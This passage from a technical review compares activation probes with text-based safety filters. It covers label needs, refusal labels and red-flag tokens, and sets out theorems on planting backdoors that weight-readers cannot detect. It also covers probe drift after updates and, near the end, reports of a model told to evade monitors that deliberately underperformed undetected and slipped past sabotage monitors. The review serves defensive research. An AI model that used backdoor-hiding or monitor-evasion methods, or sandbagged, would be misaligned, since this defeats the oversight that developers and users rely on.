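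*Optimal Discriminant Analysis in High-Dimensional Latent Factor Models* (2022) studies a more realistic case where a few hidden factors drive many measured features. It proves a lower limit on the extra error of any classifier that learns from a finite sample. The limit depends on the sample size, the number of features, the number of factors and the separation between the classes. For widely separated classes, it falls exponentially in the square of the separation. Internals can therefore reduce the need for labels if the model already separates harmful from harmless requests widely along a few directions.

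### Training with a handful of positive examples

An operator may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a few examples of the behavior it wants to catch. The formula roughly estimates how much the ordinary ones help. With five positive and five negative examples, $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$ is 0.4. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. For this probe, even an unlimited supply of negatives helps no more than doubling a small balanced set.

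In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested this with 1 to 10 positive examples. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to recognize spam emails, using either 1,750 negatives or as many negatives as positives. They also trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize dishonest answers, using either 340 negatives or a balanced set. These answers came from the MASK benchmark, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They tried linear probes, attention probes, probes on sparse autoencoder features and a comparison with class averages like Latent Guard's.

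The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
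| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce, as the formula suggests, but the benefit mostly disappeared when the spam came from a different source. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style. Probes on larger Qwen3 models usually needed fewer positives.

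The title claims more than these tests can support. The researchers acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model, and word-count filters have caught it for decades. Neither task involved harmful requests. The researchers also compared probes only with other probes, so the results don't show that using activations reduced the need for labels. They kept only examples the model could answer correctly, which is reasonable for detecting concealment, but a safety filter also has to work on requests the model gets wrong, where Karne's probes did badly.

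### Whether one kind of example covers the others

The number of labels a probe needs also depends on how varied the target is. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of test conversation, such as medical dialogues or moral dilemmas.

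On Gemma-3-27B, the probes for the first two concepts came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples, while most of the probes for instructions were well below their best. To find out why, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each set of results and used it to find how many examples produced half the total gain. The table compares training on only the tested kind with training on a mixture of all kinds.

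| What the probe detects | Examples for half the gain, tested kind only | How many times as many from a mixture | Share of the gain without the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | about 1 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | about 2 | 90% |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 11 | about 5 | about 67% |

All three concepts needed about the same number of examples per kind. The difference was in how well examples of one kind prepared the probe for another. Checkervarty suggests estimating this before collecting more data, by training on one kind, testing on the others and putting the resulting AUROC, $T$, into

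$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

where $K$ is the number of kinds and $R$ is the multiplier in the table's third column. For harmful replies, with $K = 4$ and $T = 0.86$, it gives 1.8, close to the measured value. For instructions, with $K = 6$ and $T = 0.80$, it gives 3 instead of about 5, so it is only a rough guide.

The figure of 80 examples leaves out another 290 labelled conversations, from the same sources as the test data, that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training the probes for harmful replies. The number of examples needed also varied between models, and on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B these probes were still improving at 590. Checkervarty didn't train a text classifier on the same conversations, so these counts don't show how many fewer labels a probe needs than a text classifier.

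### The errors that each source passes on

Human reviewers can label a request without knowing whether the model will answer it. A filter trained on their labels learns their definition of harm and their mistakes, and can also learn to predict refusal. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2 refused 98% of the plain harmful requests in one benchmark, so a designer who labels 100 such requests gets only about two that are harmful but answered. The other 98 are both harmful and refused, so the filter can't learn from them which of the two to detect. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by reading activations at the end of the request, where the refusal signal is weaker, but they needed examples of the model's mistakes to discover that.

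A probe trained on synthetic examples learns the generator's version of harm. When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on the same kind of conversation, those trained on real examples reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated examples reached 0.84 to 0.96. Adding more generated examples of the same kind didn't close the gap, but basing the prompts on real examples raised some results by up to 0.23. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar flaw in their synthetic data, where reassuring phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered a probe's score even when the situation was serious. GPT-4o also labelled their data, so their probes may have learned how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes", although human annotators largely agreed with it.

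The labels can also come from a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the probabilities that a fine-tuned classifier gave to whole conversations. They used about a quarter of the available conversations, and using more didn't improve the probe. The original yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. The probe read activations, which takes little compute, but its training labels came entirely from text. If the classifier consistently misses one kind of attack, the probe will learn to treat those attacks as harmless.

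The model's own refusals are the easiest labels to collect, but they introduce the most error into the filter. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter whose only signal was refusal tokens, taken from phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". On Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the filter caught 96% and 94% of harmful requests but also flagged 39% and 46% of harmless ones. It did better on Qwen3-8B, which refuses more consistently, so the quality of these labels depends on the model.

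Cleaner refusal labels wouldn't solve the problem, because the model represents refusal differently from harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found that the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies a refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer. A probe that learned only the refusal direction would respond to a shift towards harm at most a tenth as strongly as a probe aligned with the harm direction. Pushing activations along the harm direction at layer 10 made a refusal token more likely at that layer, but the effect was gone by the output. Harm was also hard to read in this model. The harmful and harmless classes were at most 0.95 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed.

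Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm directions varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. Labels based on refusals may therefore miss distinctions that human labels would capture, such as the one between fraud and violence.

Paired examples are two texts meant to differ only in whether they are harmful. They can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, because subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels out whatever the two texts share. If topic accounts for nine tenths of the variance in each activation, matching the topics reduces the variance of the error in the probe's direction to a tenth, which is as good as having ten times as many unpaired labels. Checkervarty reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected hidden backdoors in models with a probe built from a single contrasting pair.

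The filter may still learn any other difference that is consistent across the pairs. Three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies give the same prompt a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that recognizes only the topic would score 0.5. But in one of these sets, every harmless reply is a refusal written from a template. The probes averaged 0.93 on it, and a probe that recognized only the refusals could have scored as well. The probes averaged 0.74 on the one test set without shared prompts.

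### Models trained to expose a harm signal

A developer can also build a harm signal into the model, so the filter's designer doesn't have to search for one. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) describes models that learn to produce a special token when their output turns harmful. The researchers fine-tuned three small chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. They disabled each model's refusals to collect 32 harmful continuations for every harmful prompt in a benchmark's training set. They then inserted the special token, previously unused in the model's vocabulary, at a random point in each continuation and trained the model to predict it at every position up to that point. A penalty kept the model's predictions after the token close to what they had been.

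The filter raises an alarm when the token's probability exceeds a threshold, which was 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third. Access to probabilities matters here because a token with a probability of 0.001 at each of 200 positions would appear in the text of only about 18% of replies, so a filter that reads just the text would miss most of them. The model's supervision still came from the benchmark's harmful prompts, so the developer has done the labelling that the operator would otherwise have to do.

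The researchers counted a defence as successful if the model either refused or gave the token a high enough probability. The success rate therefore combines the new signal with ordinary refusals, so an operator can't use it to judge whether the token works better than a text guard. A fair test would compare the token with a text guard fine-tuned on the same continuations, at the same false positive rate and only on replies where the model didn't refuse.

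Training can also keep a signal readable without adding an output. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a model to prefer the less toxic of two responses, scored by either a text classifier or probes. New probes detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.992 after training against ten probes and 0.926 after training against one. Toxicity was harder to read after training against the text classifier. The researchers suggest that the model had to keep distinguishing toxic responses because the probe scores determined which response it should prefer. The experiment compares two training methods, so it doesn't show whether a probe on the trained model would beat an external classifier.

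### Infrared training for a filter that sees only ordinary images

A robotics experiment shows that a filter can benefit from information it receives only during training. In Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. An infrared camera shows the temperature, while an ordinary camera shows little until the wax visibly melts.

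The researchers trained three world models on 180 recorded lifts, then built a filter on each model and ran each filter 20 times. They took the labels for overheating from the infrared images. The last column gives the infrared brightness of the wax when the filter stepped in. Wax with a brightness above 0.75 counts as overheated.

| Input in use | Images the model learned to predict | Pans lifted | Infrared brightness at intervention |
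|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Ordinary and infrared | Ordinary and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third filter lifted the pan every time, although it never received an infrared image in use. The infrared training hadn't made the temperature any easier to read from an ordinary image. Kim and colleagues estimated that the first model's representation of an ordinary image removed at least 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, and the third model's only 15%, compared with 85% when both cameras were available. But predictions of whether a sequence of actions would end safely improved, with the F1 score rising from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 with both cameras. The third filter had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but not how to tell how hot the pan was, so it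 acted early and at widely varying temperatures.

Lifting the pan was the right action in every trial, so a filter that always lifted it immediately would also have scored 20 out of 20. Kim and colleagues couldn't tell whether the benefit came from a better representation or from better predictions of how the representation changes.

The language-model counterpart would be a text guard trained with information it won't have in use. Besides the harm label, an operator could train it to predict reviewers' explanations, what users later did with an answer, or the protected model's activations. Predicting activations would use white-box access during training, but the resulting filter would be black-box.

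### Whether labels can replace access

It is still unclear whether more labels would improve a text guard as much as access to internals would. Probes seem to level off early, judging by Checkervarty's curves and by Cunningham and colleagues' results with a quarter of the data. Karne's text guard improved greatly after retraining on a few hundred harmful requests in several wordings. So a probe may do better with tens of labels, and a text guard may overtake it with hundreds or thousands. But these results come from different tasks and models. McKenzie and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, but they gave the extra examples from the target setting only to the probes.

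To settle the question, researchers would have to vary access and labels in the same experiment. They could draw sets of 30 to 10,000 human-labelled requests, several times at each size, and train four filters on every set:

- a probe on the protected model's activations
- a small text guard that starts from a general language model, because a ready-made guard has already learned from thousands of labels
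- the same small guard, also trained to predict the protected model's activations
- a text guard that starts from a copy of the protected model

The researchers would record how many labels each filter needs to reach a given recall at a fixed false positive rate, on held-out kinds of harm and on harmful requests that the protected model answers.

If the probe reaches 80% recall with 100 labels and the small text guard needs 1,500, access to the activations saves 2,800 dollars in labelling at two dollars a label, plus the cost of running the guard. If the small guard never reaches 80% but the copy of the protected model does, the advantage comes from what the larger model learned in training, and a filter can have it without reading the activations of the model in use. If training the small guard to predict activations raises its recall to the probe's level, white-box access is useful while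 building the filter but unnecessary afterwards. Labels would fail to replace access only if all three text guards stopped improving before they reached the probe's recall.

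## Whether the signal stays readable

A probe works only while the model keeps representing harm in roughly the same way. A developer could make it fail deliberately, by building a model whose internals hide what it computes, or accidentally, through an ordinary update. The theorems of Ball and colleagues don't settle the deliberate case, because they cover filters that read only text. Research on backdoors also considers observers who can read every weight.

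### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behavior on inputs prepared with a secret. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can alter a few digits of an application so that the classifier approves it. The classifier still passes every ordinary test of accuracy.

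If the bank can only query the classifier, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. No efficient observer without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights. The altered classifier contains a check that recognizes prepared inputs, so a filter that located the check could run it on every application.

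The proven result is much weaker against an observer who has the full weights. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights, one built from cosine functions (random Fourier features) and one from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. No efficient observer can tell a backdoored network of either kind from an honest one. The proof for cosine networks assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard. In both cases the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

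Two later papers extend the white-box result to deeper networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method if the developer obfuscates the network afterwards. The method is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) works without obfuscation, but only for certain network designs.

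| Result with full weights | Networks covered | Assumption behind undetectability | Who can't detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Lattice problems are hard | Efficient observers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard | Efficient observers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that the developer obfuscates after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Efficient observers |
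| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs, and later layers that roughly preserve distances | None | All observers, apart from a small advantage over guessing |

The last result is the strongest on detection, but its backdoor instead lets the network's creator find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Networks of this design without the backdoor contain such pairs too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the creator of a backdoored network can find its pairs efficiently.

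Chatbots mostly fall outside these theorems, because their first layer is trained rather than fixed at random and an operator can decline to use an obfuscated model. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models, assuming there is a way to hide messages in ordinary text, but they describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

The theorems also require an attacker who controls more than the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through its training labels. If the training procedure can learn the rule from those labels, a defender can learn it by running the same procedure on the same number of labelled examples. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the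 attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko gives the defender full access to the weights, but the central proof doesn't use that access. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which reading the weights doesn't necessarily provide.

### Deciding about a single input

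A safety filter doesn't have to certify a whole model. It has to judge the input it has just received, which can be easier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a version of this task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$, along with a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
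3. The attacker builds a second function $f^*$ in the class, which differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function. If computing power is unlimited, the highest probability of winning is

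$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and the VC dimension again measures how many inputs the class can label in every possible way. The defender therefore wins reliably when $\varepsilon$ is far smaller than one over the VC dimension. Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against here, because a limit on how much $f^*$ can change restricts the attacker.

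The defender's winning strategy is to label a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from those labels, and compare the two functions on the input in question. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in 100,000. A sample of 20,000 has about an 82% chance of containing no changed input, and a function learned from unchanged labels errs on at most 0.5% of inputs. By repeating this many times and taking a majority vote, the defender can reduce the chance of losing to about 1.5%. For a network with a VC dimension in the billions, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one input in billions.

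This strategy needs only the suspect function's outputs, not human labels or the weights, but it takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can learn any function in it to any desired accuracy from random examples in reasonable time. Some classes are hard to learn but still easy to defend. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, even with the circuit's full description.

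Decision trees show how reading the internals can work better than learning. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoor can change the output on at most one input in $2^{40}$. If the trigger passes through $k_1$ questions in the original tree and $k_2$ in the altered one, the backdoor also changes the output on every input that gives the same answers to those questions. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(k_1+k_2)}$ of the total, so $k_1+k_2$ is at least 40, and at least one of the two paths has 20 or more questions. In the original tree, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of following a path that long. The defender can therefore flag any input that passes through 20 or more questions.

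The path length is visible while the tree runs, and it is almost enough to tell whether the input is a trigger. The defender also knows from the proof to read this quantity, so needs no labelled examples. Supporters of white-box filters hope for this sort of advantage, but Christiano and colleagues have no comparable method for neural networks.

They worry that a model could learn to cooperate during training and misbehave elsewhere. They acknowledge that the game doesn't match this case, because it draws its trigger at random, whereas a trained model might misbehave on inputs that aren't random. Learning a new function might then reproduce the problem. But a developer has the model's training history, which might reveal the trigger and which the defender in the game doesn't have.

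A user can sometimes correct an output without deciding whether the input is a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the most common result over many repetitions is almost certainly correct. The researchers prove similar guarantees for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. Their methods need only queries, but the task of judging whether a text is harmful has no known structure of this kind.

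All these impossibility results concern someone who designs a model to deceive anyone reading its internals. They don't show that a deployed chatbot contains such a backdoor, or that ordinary training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to read in a looser sense.

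### Probes after a model update

Ordinary model updates can unintentionally break a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes kept nearly the same AUROC when moved to chat and distilled versions of a model, but the stable AUROC overstates how usable they remained. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) points out that, at their default threshold, the same probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound alarming on the distilled models than before.

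Other probes transfer less well. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes probes that judge a model's responses. Probes from the chat versions had an AUROC of only 0.717 on the base model for Mistral and 0.700 for Llama. Between model families, the probes' directions had cosines below 0.02, close to the 0.016 that is typical of two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. An operator who switches to another family therefore has to train a new probe.

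Resetting the threshold is the easiest repair, but it only works if the probe still ranks items well. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests probes from intact models on versions of those models compromised by fine-tuning on a few examples. New thresholds helped in the worst cases but made almost no difference in the best. The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 5% and got between 4% and 9% on new harmless prompts. They set each threshold so that about five of 100 harmless prompts scored above it. With so few prompts above the threshold, chance may explain much of the difference from 5%.

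If an update has moved the signal to a different direction, the operator can sometimes follow it without new labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes drifted as training continued, and that a simple correction restored them in all nine cases tested. The method runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts and fits a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $c$ so that $a_{\text{old}} \approx M a_{\text{new}} + c$. For a linear probe, substituting this into the original formula gives

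$$w \cdot a_{\text{old}} + b \;\approx\; (M^{\top} w) \cdot a_{\text{new}} + (w \cdot c + b)$$

which is another linear probe, with new weights and a new constant. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the loss, so the update had also stretched or mixed some directions. The repaired probe inherits the old one's mistakes, and the correction can't restore information that the new model no longer represents.

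Refitting from scratch also takes little compute when the label depends only on the text. A harmful request stays harmful after the model changes, so the operator can run the old labelled examples through the new model and record the new activations. For 3,000 examples of 500 tokens each, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take under 20 minutes on hardware that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. To confirm a strict threshold, the operator also has to run thousands more harmless examples through the new model.

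Labels about the model itself require more work, since an update can change them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a model is becoming broadly misaligned during fine-tuning. Calibrating it requires labelled training runs and tests of the resulting models' behavior, which take more resources than the monitoring does. The calibrated monitor sometimes worked on other models, but it failed when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned. In that case, recalibrating didn't restore a comparably good balance between detection and false alarms.

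Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behavior while leaving a usable signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the average harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83 in a model that had received its safety training through a small add-on to the weights. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that jailbreaks against a version of Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 5.8% of the time before harmless fine-tuning and half the time afterward. Blocking the responses that a probe flagged cut the rate to 4.2%, with a small increase in unnecessary refusals. A probe can therefore be a useful backup when an update might weaken a model's refusals.

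New kinds of input can cause as much trouble as a new model. Long inputs did so for Google's attention probe, and indirect wording did so for text guards. But an update to the protected model affects only the probe, so an operator who updates the model every few weeks has to count repeated testing as part of the work of maintaining the probe.

### Training pressure and written reasoning

Training a model against a monitor can remove the signal the monitor reads without removing the behavior. Developers say they can avoid this by keeping monitors out of training, but the signal could still fade for other reasons, such as a change in the model's design or in the rest of its training.

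Written reasoning is the clearest example from a deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, says that the model's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast, citing OpenAI's system card, puts controllability at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

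OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model deliberately underperformed on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, so the company suggests that successful evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

These tests show what Astra can do when told to hide, and OpenAI says its findings rest largely on such tests. But the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on the company's standard evaluations of how much the reasoning reveals about misbehavior. The Stack quotes the card as finding this decline across most output lengths.

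A model can reveal less in its reasoning without behaving worse. OpenAI reports that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the monitors in that simulation relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be because misbehavior had become harder to notice.

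The cause of the decline is unclear. Forkast links it to recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. More of the computation can then happen without appearing in the text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about the design's effect on Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following the precedent and extending the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

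Less informative reasoning is a limited problem for an ordinary safety filter, because a harmful answer is still visible in the response. It matters more for detecting concealment, where the written reasoning may be the only text that reveals the model's purpose. OpenAI says the results show a need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. One obvious option is to use a probe, which could read the activations produced by repeated passes through the layers. But the changes that made Astra's reasoning less informative may also have changed its activations, and the overview does not report how well probes work on them.
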